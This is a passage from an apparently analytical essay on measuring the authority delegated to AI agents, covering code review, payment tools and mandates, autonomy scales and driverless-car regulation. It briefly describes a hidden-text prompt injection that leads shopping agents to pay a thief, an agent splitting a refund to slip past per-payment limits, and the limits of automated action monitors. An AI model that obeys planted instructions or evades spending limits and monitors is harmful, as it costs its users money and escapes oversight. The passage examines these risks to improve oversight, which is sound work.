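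If the reports are right, Amazon restored human checks and concentrated them where mistakes would do the most damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but it did so only after the outages. Treadwell acknowledged in the documents that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

### What a company would have to publish

Companies could make unreviewed code measurable without revealing the code itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies take random samples of AI-generated work and record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and when any defects came to light. For outsiders to judge how much authority agents have over a company's code, it would need to publish at least:

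- how many changes it merged, how many of them AI wrote, and how it decides what counts as AI-written
- how many changes had a comment from a human reviewer, a silent human approval, only an AI review, or no review, and whether the person who prompted the agent can count as the reviewer
- which changes can merge without a person's approval, and when those rules changed
- the same counts by how much damage a fault could do
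- how many people review code, how many hours they spend on it and how large the changes are
- how many planted errors reviewers catch, and how many good changes they refuse
- how many defects people found before merging, after merging and after release, by severity and by whether a person had reviewed the change

The company would need to report the same figures for human-written code and for the period before it used agents. Otherwise readers couldn't tell whether its habits had changed or it had always worked that way.

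Defect counts would be misleading without figures on how much of the code reviewers read. If reviewers read less, they find fewer defects before merging, so the code can look better even as the checks get worse. Companies could help by also publishing when people found each defect, because less review would leave more defects to turn up after release.

Many changes are written partly by a person and partly by AI, which makes them hard to classify. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* mentions a proposed labelling standard from Cursor that could help. A company could also report mixed changes separately.

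Suppose a company reported that it merged 10,000 changes in a quarter. AI wrote 8,000 of them, and no person reviewed 2,400 of those 8,000. AI would then have written 80% of all changes, but 24% would be both AI-written and unreviewed. If 2,300 of the unreviewed changes were to internal tools and 100 were to the system that takes customers' payments, the 100 would probably matter more than the other 2,300.

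## Tools that act and money that agents may spend

A faulty change to a payment system can cost a company money, but an agent with a payment tool, an account to draw on and permission to pay can spend the money itself. Published tools are evidence of what agents could be allowed to do. But perhaps nobody installs a published tool for sending cryptocurrency, or everyone who does approves each transfer by hand. Payment records are evidence of what agents did.

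### The study of 177,436 tools

In their study of the Model Context Protocol, Majeed and colleagues examined the applications that run agents. Stein, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied the tools that these applications connect to. He collected 177,436 tools that developers published in 19,388 bundles, called servers, between November 2024 and February 2026.

A language model sorted the tools into those that read data (perception), analyse it (reasoning) or change something (action). People who labelled samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time.

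Only 36% of the published tools were action tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% at the start of the period to 65% at the end. (A blog post by Stein gives 24% for the start and the same 65% for the end.) Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Among tools from registered companies, action tools' share rose more, from 21% to 71%.

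Developers increasingly give agents tools that can change things, but this trend does not show that agents make more changes without approval, since an agent with a browser tool might ask before every click.

### What downloads leave out

Stein uses downloads as a proxy for usage. Each installation counts as one download, no matter how often the developer then uses the server. A developer who reinstalls it on a new virtual machine every morning therefore adds a download every day. The figures exclude remotely hosted servers and connectors built into chatbots. Stein warns that the download counts may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones they use in routine work.

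The 65% also depends on how Stein allocates downloads. He had download figures only for whole servers, so he counted each download as one use of every tool in the server. Suppose a server has one tool that reads web pages and nine that click, type and scroll. Each download then adds nine uses to the action class and one to perception, even if the agent only reads pages. If browser servers split their functions into many small action tools, the action share of downloads could be much higher than the action share of tool calls.

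### Tools that can make payments

Stein also had the model place each server on a scale for payments:

| Level | What the server can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to payments | Editing files |
| 1 | Read payment information | Viewing past transactions |
| 2 | Request a payment | Creating a payment link |
| 3 | Pay through another company | Charging a card through Stripe |
| 4 | Pay directly, with full control | Sending cryptocurrency from a wallet |

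He calls this a scale of payment autonomy, but it ranks tools by what they can do, not by the role left to a human. A level 4 tool may need a person's approval for every transfer, while a level 3 tool may need none.

The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The blog post, which stops a month earlier, reports a rise from 46 to "over 1,200". The paper's text describes these as servers that can execute payments, but its chart caption describes them as servers with any payment tools, so the count may include some that only display invoices or create links.

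The 34-fold rise in payment servers roughly matched the 36-fold rise in published tools of all kinds over the same period, so it doesn't indicate a particular rush into payments. Publishing a server also became easier. The share of new servers that showed signs of an AI coding agent having helped write them rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

The scale gives general computer-use tools a 0, but they may be the simplest way for an agent to pay. An agent that controls a browser could buy something from any shop where its user has saved a card, without needing a payment server.

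Stein's count may still be useful as an early warning. Regulators who see payment tools spreading can ask banks and payment companies whether agents are using them. A server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and the official version followed in April. Many of the payment servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer can be impossible to reverse.

### How a buyer authorises an agent's payments

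Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of rules for proving to a shop and a payment company that a buyer authorised an agent's purchase. In April 2026 Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers what it may pay.

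If the buyer is present, they see the final basket and price and sign both the checkout mandate and the payment mandate. The payment mandate lists the payee, the amount and the card or account. It also contains a code computed from the basket, so the agent can't use the mandate to pay for something else. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the basket, and the company that supplies the card details checks the payment mandate.

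A buyer who will be absent signs "open" mandates in advance, which set limits on the purchase without specifying exactly what to buy. The agent then chooses a purchase within those limits and signs the final mandates with its own key. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* gives the example of an agent that buys event tickets the moment they go on sale. The open mandate is a standing permission, and the purchase is an autonomous action because nobody approved it specifically.

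AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a buyer can set, including a minimum and maximum for each payment, a total budget, a list of allowed payees, a range of dates and a number of repeat payments. In the specification's worked example, an open mandate lets the agent pay one shop up to $200 within an hour, and the agent signs a payment of $199 thirteen seconds later.

The total budget is for mandates that allow repeat payments. If the only limit were on each payment, an agent could get around it by splitting a large payment into smaller ones, as The Next Web's refund agent did when it split a $400 refund into four.

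The AP2 specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary code, not a language model, to show the mandate to the buyer and to check payments against the limits. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts are evidence of what the buyer and each company saw, but they can't show that the buyer read the screen before signing. The specification leaves the method of settling disputes to others.

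Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for cards. Visa's *Find and Buy with AI* describes one in which the consumer sets spending limits and conditions, and only the consumer can tell the agent when to activate a payment credential. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that the consumer can set a dollar limit, restrict the agent to certain kinds of merchant or ask to approve purchases as they happen. Visa's scheme therefore covers purchases with or without the buyer present, depending on the consumer's settings.

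Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a substitute code and verifies that the buyer authorised the agent. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that the shop and the buyer's bank can both see that an agent is involved. A companion product, Verifiable Intent, records what the buyer wanted. A FIDO Alliance working group is drawing on AP2 and Verifiable Intent to write common specifications, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

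The x402 protocol lets software buy from other software, as when an agent pays a few cents for a piece of data. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a post on the blog of the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, explains the steps. The agent requests the data, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay, and a go-between called a facilitator checks the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain. No human reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the settlement, so any spending limit has to come from outside this process, such as from a small balance in the agent's wallet.

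Approving an agent's small payments one by one would make little economic sense. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* estimates that each approval takes 3 to 10 cents' worth of a person's time, valued at $25 an hour. Approving a one-cent payment would therefore cost at least three times as much as the payment itself. The obvious alternative is to set a budget in advance, which takes no more of the person's time as the number of payments grows.

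### How much money agents move

x402 payments are recorded on public blockchains, so anyone can add them up. But a script that pays on a fixed schedule leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge counted 198.9 million payments, totaling $52.7 million, made between May 2025 and September 2026. He then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers.

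To estimate how much of the rest came from agents, he used a permissive test and a strict one. The permissive test counts payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, on the assumption that an agent tries different services while a script keeps paying the same price. The strict test also requires that the payer continued this pattern for months and either appeared in a public register of agents or paid more than one seller.

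| x402 payments, May 2025 to September 2026 | Value |
|---|---|
| All payments | $52.7 million |
| After removing suspicious flows | $25.6 million |
| Possibly from agents (permissive test) | About $1.9 million |
| Probably from agents (strict test) | About $0.15 million |

Even the permissive figure may be too low. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that keeps paying one service the same price would look like a script. The dollar threshold may matter more, because payments above $1 made up about 95% of x402's value in early 2026, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis in crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. A test that requires an average below $1 therefore probably excludes most of the money, regardless of who sent it.

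Other researchers also discard a large part of the total. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* uses data from the firm Artemis and reports $15.0 million across 109.6 million transactions up to April 21, 2026, after removing identified wash trades and tests. The same page describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but these totals imply about 14 cents.

Forkast reports Artemis's estimate that about half of x402 transactions are artificial. Some are self-dealing, in which one wallet is both buyer and seller, and others are wash trades, in which the seller's money returns to the buyer. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* gives an average artificial share of 64% for the three months to early February 2026, with a one-day peak of 90%. Artemis doesn't publish its full method because people could then evade it, but this also means outsiders can't check it.

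According to CryptoSlate, the adjusted volume peaked at $5.15 million in November 2025 and had fallen by 77% by around May 2026, which leaves about $1.2 million.

Visa and Mastercard handle far more money but publish less about agents. In December 2025, Visa reported "hundreds" of controlled purchases by agents. By October 2026, its chief executive still described agent payments as "very small" next to the rest of the business (Hobart-Williams, 2026, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*). Visa processed 281 billion transactions that year and didn't disclose how many came from agents. Mastercard's management also said its agent payment numbers were not yet significant but were rising every week.

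Hobart-Williams also reports research, cited by Mastercard in July, that puts agents' share of global e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of value. The research covers "agent-mediated" purchases, which could include purchases where an agent found the product but a person paid, so the share that agents paid for without approval could be far smaller.

Buyers have good reasons to hold back. Visa published a benchmark in November 2026 that gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television for a customer who doesn't mention every requirement at first. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. So in about 23% of all runs, a model either bought something that didn't meet the requirements it had identified or bought without uncovering all of them. Visa also found that only 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for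 them.

The small volumes fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people wait for evidence of reliability before they delegate consequential decisions. The payment industry, however, made delegation possible before it published such evidence. The AP2 protocol supported purchases by absent buyers about seven months before Visa published its benchmark, which doesn't yet test checkout or payment. Few buyers seem to have used the option.

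### Two measures of spending authority

Payment volumes alone don't show who approved what. The unapproved spending share does this for money that agents have already spent:

unapproved spending share = value of agent-initiated payments that nobody approved individually / value of all agent-initiated payments

A payment is agent-initiated here if an agent chose at least some of its terms, such as the payee or the amount.

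The other measure, spending under standing limits, is the total that agents could pay in a given period without further approval. For each permission, this is the smallest of three amounts: the total budget, the limit per payment multiplied by the number of payments allowed, and the money in the account.

Suppose the online shop lets an agent pay up to $100 at a time, up to 12 times a month, from an account that holds $5,000. The agent could spend $1,200 a month. A monthly budget could lower this to $1,000. If the shop set neither a budget nor a maximum number of payments, the agent could spend the whole $5,000. If two agents share the account, their limits can't simply be added, because together they can't spend more than it holds.

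The two measures can move in opposite directions. In March, the shop has one purchasing agent with a standing limit of $500 a month. The agent spends $400 on packaging without approval, and the owner approves another $600 of purchases one by one. By September, the shop has ten such agents, each with its own account and the same $500 limit. Together they spend $900 without approval and prepare $5,100 of large stock orders, which the owner approves individually.

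| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Paid without individual approval | $400 | $900 |
| Paid with individual approval | $600 | $5,100 |
| Unapproved spending share | 40% | 15% |
| Spending under standing limits | $500 | $5,000 |

Suppose a supplier's website contains hidden text that tricks every agent into paying a thief. The shop could lose $500 this way in March and $5,000 in September, even though the unapproved share alone suggests that the owner has taken back control. The owner's careful reading of the stock orders wouldn't prevent any of that loss, because the agents could pay without asking.

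The second measure can also mislead, because people often set limits well above what they expect an agent to spend. The shop's agents used 80% of their limit in March and 18% in September. If the owner halved every limit in October, the measure would fall to $2,500, even though the agents might buy the same things as before. A company would therefore need to publish the amount spent alongside both measures.

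AP2's mandates contain much of the data needed to measure delegated spending. If the agent's key signed the final mandate, nobody approved that purchase individually, and the open mandate behind it contains the limits. A payment company could use the mandates it checks to calculate the share of purchases that nobody approved individually. It couldn't calculate how much agents may spend under standing limits, because it sees an open mandate only when an agent presents it, so its total would omit unused permissions, which could be the largest. The companies that show buyers the consent screen would have to report those.

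### Standing orders and algorithmic trading

People let machines make payments without individual approval long before AI agents existed. With a standing order, for example, a bank might pay a tenant's rent of $1,200 on the first of every month. The tenant chose the payee, amount and date, so the bank's software decides nothing. The payment isn't agent-initiated, and both measures correctly exclude it.

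The result is less sensible if the tenant gives an agent the same job. AP2 allows a mandate for one payee, one amount and twelve monthly payments. This mandate would add $14,400 a year to spending under standing limits, although the agent, much like the bank's software, can do little except make the payments or fail to make them. A mandate to spend $14,400 at any shop would add the same amount but let the agent decide almost everything. The measure should therefore separate money with a fixed payee and amount from money that an agent can direct.

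Algorithmic trading programs place orders without a person approving each one, and these trades are harder to classify. If a programmer wrote a fixed rule, such as selling a share when its price falls below $50, the programmer selected the trade, as with the nightly backup. If a language model reads the news and decides what to buy, the trade is agent-initiated. If a program learned its strategy from past prices, researchers could reasonably classify the trade either way.

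Their choice would greatly affect the unapproved spending share. Suppose a trading program with $1 million of capital buys and sells shares worth $50 million in a month. Adding its trades to the shop's September payments would raise the share from 15% to 99.99%, although the shop had not changed. Figures for purchases and trades are informative only if researchers report them separately.

The second measure also fails for trading, because the program can spend the same $1 million again each time it sells. The total it could spend in a month has no clear limit, but it can lose at most $1 million if it trades only with its own capital and never sells shares it doesn't hold. It is therefore better to measure a trading program's authority by the largest position it may hold, or by how much it may lose before it has to stop.

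## Autonomy levels for deployed systems

Limits on spending or trading position size measure delegated authority only for agents that handle money. Autonomy levels rank systems by the role a human keeps, so in principle one scale can cover a trading program, a coding agent and a car.

### What a level adds to a percentage

Suppose two cars each steer themselves for 95% of their miles. The first owner must watch the road the whole time and be ready to brake. The second may sleep on the motorway, because the car will pull over safely if something goes wrong. Both cars steer themselves equally often, but the second owner has also handed over the job of noticing trouble.

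SAE International, an engineering standards body, separates these cases in J3016, its standard for driving automation, which dates from 2014. The first car is at level 2, where the driver supervises while the car steers and controls its speed. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals. The second car is at level 4, where nobody has to take over as long as the car stays within the conditions its makers specify. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

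In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied the remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. In the version researchers usually cite, the computer acts at level 5 if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts without waiting and informs the person afterwards. If the operator is away and doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Counting the actions each system carries out on a normal day might not show this difference.

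### Five roles for the user

In a Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents' autonomy by what the user does. They illustrate each level with the same model and tools, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | How the work on the report goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises documents on request. |
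| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan and divides the work. The agent reads reports while the user analyses data, and the user can take over at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can comment but may have no way to take over directly. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off. |
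| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its log and switch it off. |

Microsoft Copilot fits level 1. A footnote in the Knight First Amendment Institute paper puts OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at level 2 despite its name.

A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. A log would show one human input in each case, but the level 4 user has only reacted to the agent's choice, like the developer who picked one of three plans.

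Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit a working copy of the agent and evidence that it operates at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and then certify a maximum level for that combination of model, tools and environment. If the developer later added a tool that can change a database, it would need to renew the certificate. Other developers could use certificates to predict how agents will work together. For example, a team of only level 1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for instructions.

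A certificate would make it harder to sell agents with hidden autonomy, but it would set only a maximum autonomy level. A customer may run a level 4 agent at level 2, or loosen its settings after the tests. Always-allow rules change the user's role without changing the model or the tools, so the certificate would also have to cover permission settings.

A more basic problem is that the paper's suggested test measures how much help an agent needs, although the paper's central argument is that autonomy can be a design choice separate from capability. An agent attempts a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then closer help until the agent reaches that rate, and the amount of help needed determines the level. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with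 advice. It is at level 5 if the required rate is 50%, level 4 if it is 80%, and level 3 if it is 90%. A better model would also raise the level, even if the developer still made it ask before every step.

### Inspecting the code

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) presents a code inspection method that scores an agent's impact and oversight without running it. Cihon and colleagues demonstrated the method on applications built with AutoGen, Microsoft's agent framework. A developer can set an AutoGen agent to request human input every time it receives a message, only when the conversation is about to end, or never, and an inspector can find this setting in minutes.

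Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept code inspection as a low-effort first check, but object that it doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. Two shops could run identical code that requires an employee to approve every refund, but one employee might check each order while the other approves them all without looking. The important limits may also lie outside the code. A function called "send payment" could connect to a test account or to the company's real one, depending on which password the operator supplies at startup. Outsiders can inspect only the code they can obtain, which excludes much of what runs on a vendor's own servers.

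Inspecting a system can show that a human check is missing more reliably than it can show that a check works. If neither the code nor anything outside it ever pauses for a person, no one approves the agent's actions individually.

### The levels of released agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents and uses the five user roles to describe them. Agents that work mainly through chat are at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents are at levels 4 to 5 and give the user little opportunity to step in during a task. Business platforms are at levels 1 to 2 while a customer is designing an agent and at levels 3 to 5 once the agent is running.

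The index relies on public documentation and correspondence with developers, so it indicates what products allow, not how people use them. It also counts products without weighting them by number of users. Browser agents rank high, whereas Operator received level 2 in 2025. Newer products may leave less to the user, or the raters may have drawn the boundaries between levels differently.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

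An index of products at one moment can't show whether people are delegating more decisions to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic applied a scale to its own research and development over time. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measurements that would let the public follow AI development. The other two cover how agents are overseen and how computing power is allocated.

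Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It has six levels, from AL0 to AL5:

- At AL0, people work without AI. AL1 and AL2 cover involvement short of collaboration.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
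- At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution with no human involved.

The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. None was at AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3 itself. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "collaborates" on about 90% of the work, mistaking the share at AL3 or above for the share at AL3 alone.

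Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. If a model always gave AI too much credit, both the February and August figures would be too high, but the rise could still be real. But the evidence may also have changed. Agents that keep detailed notes would leave more traces in the August records than a researcher who settled a question in conversation.

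As with Gartner's 15%, the share could also rise without people giving up any work they used to lead, if Claude mostly led extra experiments that nobody had time for before. This would still greatly expand what agents do, but it would be different from Claude taking over a quarter of the existing work.

The word "leads" also conflates doing the work with having authority over it. A developer could give Claude a one-line request, approve every command it runs, and read all the code before merging it. This would fit AL4 because Claude would do most of the task from a high-level prompt, even though the developer could refuse any step. AL4 would also fit a case where a researcher only glances at the final result.

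The oversight figures in the same publication suggest that human approval of each step is rare. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked all their actions before execution. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. A second automated system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to humans. Employees presumably looked at much of the agents' work as part of their jobs, which these figures don't cover. But an AI did the checking that applied to every action, and its block rate, like a human reviewer's refusal rate, doesn't show how many bad actions it let through.

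METR, the organisation behind the time horizon, provides some outside evidence about how far Anthropic has automated its research. It estimated that the company was improving its models in October at about twice the earlier rate. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves), quotes METR as saying it was told that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, not fully autonomous contributions. That fits the index's finding of no work at AL5, although Anthropic seems to be the source of both. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

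thezvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and the company is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. The first half extends a measured trend, though over a short period. The second half is weaker, because the share at AL5 is still zero and gives no trend to extend. Moving work from AL4 to AL5 would also require Anthropic to stop supervising it, which is a decision the company could refuse to make even if its models were capable enough.

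All these figures come from one company that builds the agents it uses and employs people who know them unusually well. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much authority a bank or a hospital delegates to its agents.

### One coding agent on two scales

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, the draft that proposed tests with planted errors, has its own scale, adapted partly from the one for cars. At T0, an agent can only read or suggest. At T1, it helps with single actions that a person starts. At T2, it carries out a task of several steps, but a person approves every action that matters. At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4, it acts without waiting for approval, software blocks anything outside its limits, and it falls back to a tested safe state if it can't continue. The draft's example of T4 is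 a system that declines suspicious card payments within milliseconds. If nobody has specified the agent's limits or what happens when it can't continue, its status is U, for "unprofiled".

The table shows how the online shop's coding agent could rank on both scales, depending on how the shop uses it.

| How the shop uses the agent | User-role level | Financial services tier |
|---|---|---|
| The developer edits the plan, then reads and approves every edit and command | 2 | T2 |
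| The settings are the same, but the developer approves without reading | 2 | T3 |
| The agent works alone and asks only when it is stuck | 4 | T3 |
| The agent works overnight with no way for anyone to intervene except an off-switch. Software confines it to a copy of the code, and it has a tested safe stop. | 5 | T4 |
| The agent works overnight in the same way, with access to the live shop and no stated limits | 5 | U |

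The agent has the same level on the role-based scale in the first two rows because that scale ranks how the agent is designed to work. The financial scale requires evidence that approvals are substantive, so careless approval moves the agent from T2 to T3 even though no setting has changed.

The two overnight runs get the same role-based level because nobody can steer either of them. On the financial scale, one is a well-contained system and the other doesn't qualify for any tier. Most people would care far more about that difference than about whether the developer could have commented on the plan. However, the role-based scale distinguishes a developer whom the agent consults throughout from one who only supplies a missing password, while the financial scale could place both arrangements at T3.

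Some of these classifications are debatable. A developer can usually open and edit the files while a coding agent works, and that ability is a feature of level 2 even if the developer never uses it. The sales tax session is even harder to classify. The developer approved a plan and five commands, but an unread settings file let the agent email a customer. On the role-based scale, the session is at level 2 or 3. On the financial scale, it is arguably U, because nobody had deliberately decided whether the agent could send email. If the shop blocked the mail tool, the session could qualify for a tier, but its role-based level would not change.

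A company that reports half its agents at "level 3" therefore tells outsiders little unless it names the scale. Levels on one scale can't be converted to the other, because the two scales classify the same arrangements by different properties.

### Averages, ranges and declared levels

Autonomy levels are ordered, but the distances between them have no fixed size, so averaging them can be misleading. Suppose one company does all its work at level 3 and another does half at level 1 and half at level 5. Both average 3, although only the second lets agents work where nobody can steer them. Renaming level 5 as level 10 would raise the second company's average to 5.5 without changing the order of the levels. Anthropic's economic index reported an average autonomy rating of 3.4 for Claude.ai conversations, which has this weakness. Reporting the share of work at or above a given level avoids it,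 because renumbering the levels doesn't change that share.

A higher autonomy level doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that a T4 system with a tested safe stop may be safer than a T3 system that depends on an inattentive person. It also considers an agent that reads data with full autonomy less risky, other factors aside, than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, though sensitive data can change the comparison.

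A single level rarely fits a whole product. Claude Code can fall in any row of the table above, depending on its settings and the user's habits. Even within one task, an agent may gather information on its own but need approval to act on it. For this reason, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that engineers rate four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A platform on which employees build their own agents is even harder to rank. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its Eliza platform. The financial services draft proposes that such a platform have a maximum level for all its agents, enforced in software. This limits the worst case but doesn't show how many agents operate near the maximum.

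A company's declared level may also differ from the one it practises, and not only because people approve without reading. A bank's policy might describe an agent as read-only while the agent's login lets it change records. Under the draft, assessors record such conflicts and then test what the agent can do. Each level applies to one deployment for a limited time, because a new model, tool or login can make the old level wrong. Neither a count of declared levels nor an out-of-date certificate would reflect these changes.

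### The share of work at each level

The most useful statistic would be the share of work done at each autonomy level in practice, split by how much is at stake. A single overall share can move in the wrong direction. For example, a company might do 900 low-stakes and 100 high-stakes tasks a month and count how many are at level 4 or 5 of the role-based scale.

| Tasks at level 4 or 5 | June | December |
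|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 450 of 900 (50%) | 400 of 900 (44%) |
| High stakes | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All tasks | 455 of 1,000 (45.5%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) |

The overall share fell slightly, while the company gave agents much more freedom in the work where mistakes cost most.

The split needs categories of stakes that different companies would apply in the same way. The financial services draft has twelve classes of action, based mainly on how reversible the actions are. The classes start with reading data and include contacting customers, moving money, changing who has access to a system, and creating further agents. A company could report the levels for each class without agreeing with anyone on how many edits equal one payment. It would still have to choose a unit of work and keep it fixed.

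Anthropic's index already tracks the share of work at each level over time, but the 26% figure doesn't distinguish between the kinds of work Claude leads. Leading the cleanup of old test code is very different from leading changes to the monitor that checks the other agents. If Anthropic reported these separately, outsiders could tell whether the rise since February includes work that keeps its agents under control.

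## How institutions have granted authority to machines before

Judging whether people are giving agents authority unusually fast requires knowing the usual pace. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations will want evidence of reliability before they grant authority. Machines already drive cars, renew prescriptions, remove social media posts and trade shares, under rules with known dates. Regulators followed the predicted order, at least roughly, for driving and prescriptions. For social media and share trading, machines had been making decisions for years before regulators wrote some of the most important rules.

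### Driverless cars in California

In 2012 California passed a law that let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a driver on board. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for these tests in 2014 and began to allow cars without a driver in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

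A company first tests its cars with a driver who can take control, then tests without one, and then applies for a deployment permit, which lets it charge for rides. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission.

By June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test cars with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six had received a permit to test cars without a driver, and three had received a permit to deploy them without a driver. Some of the companies that did not reach deployment may have run short of money rather than failed on safety.

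For years the stages required little fixed evidence. The state first set a minimum number of test miles for each stage in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum as 50,000 miles per stage for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. A company must also prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. It must describe how its evidence supports the argument, but doesn't have to submit all of the evidence.

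The mileage requirement is weak evidence on its own. If a car completes n miles without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n per mile, at 95% confidence. For 50,000 miles, that upper limit is about one crash every 16,700 miles, and most people drive much further than that between crashes. Meeting the requirement therefore doesn't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, though the test miles can expose a bad system early.

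### Why California stopped counting takeovers

Under the 2018 rules, companies with a testing permit reported every year how many miles their cars had driven themselves, and when and why the self-driving system had been switched off. These "disengagements" included system failures and cases where the test driver took over for safety. The number of takeovers per mile seems to measure how much supervision a car needs.

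Suppose two companies test equally good cars for 10,000 miles each. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts, and they do so 20 times. The second tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they take over 4 times. The second company's takeover rate is one-fifth of the first's, even though it put other people on the road at greater risk. A company could also lower its rate by testing on quiet roads, and neither method requires a false report.

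The California DMV abolished the reports in 2026, but for a different reason. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that they included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some commenters on the draft rules had also argued that the reporting could be burdensome. The interruption rate for coding agents has a similar flaw, because it also depends on both the supervisor's caution and the machine's quality.

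The reports also covered less of the driving as companies gained authority, because companies had to report takeovers for cars operating under a testing permit but not under a deployment permit. All testing permit holders together logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles from the start of 2023 to September 2025, just over half of them with passengers.

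Companies now report a takeover only if a test driver was responding to a failure that kept the system from driving reliably. They must also report crashes, total miles and immobilisations for test and commercial cars, and hard braking for test cars. An immobilisation is a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away.

The new measures depend less on how nervous a test driver is, but a company still has to judge which takeovers followed a system failure. The definition of immobilisation may also exclude many of the stops during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. According to the California State Assembly, the cars eventually completed their trips. If they did so without a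 human driver, their stops would not count as immobilisations, however long the cars blocked the road.

### Remote help for driverless cars

A car with nobody at the wheel may still get human help. The 2026 rules distinguish between a remote driver, who does some or all of the driving from elsewhere, and a remote assistant, who gives the car advice or a new goal when it can't handle a situation. The remote assistant is similar to a developer who answers a coding agent's question.

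Companies must train their remote assistants and tell the DMV about them. Assistants need a driving licence, but it can be from another country, so they may work abroad. Remote staff must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.

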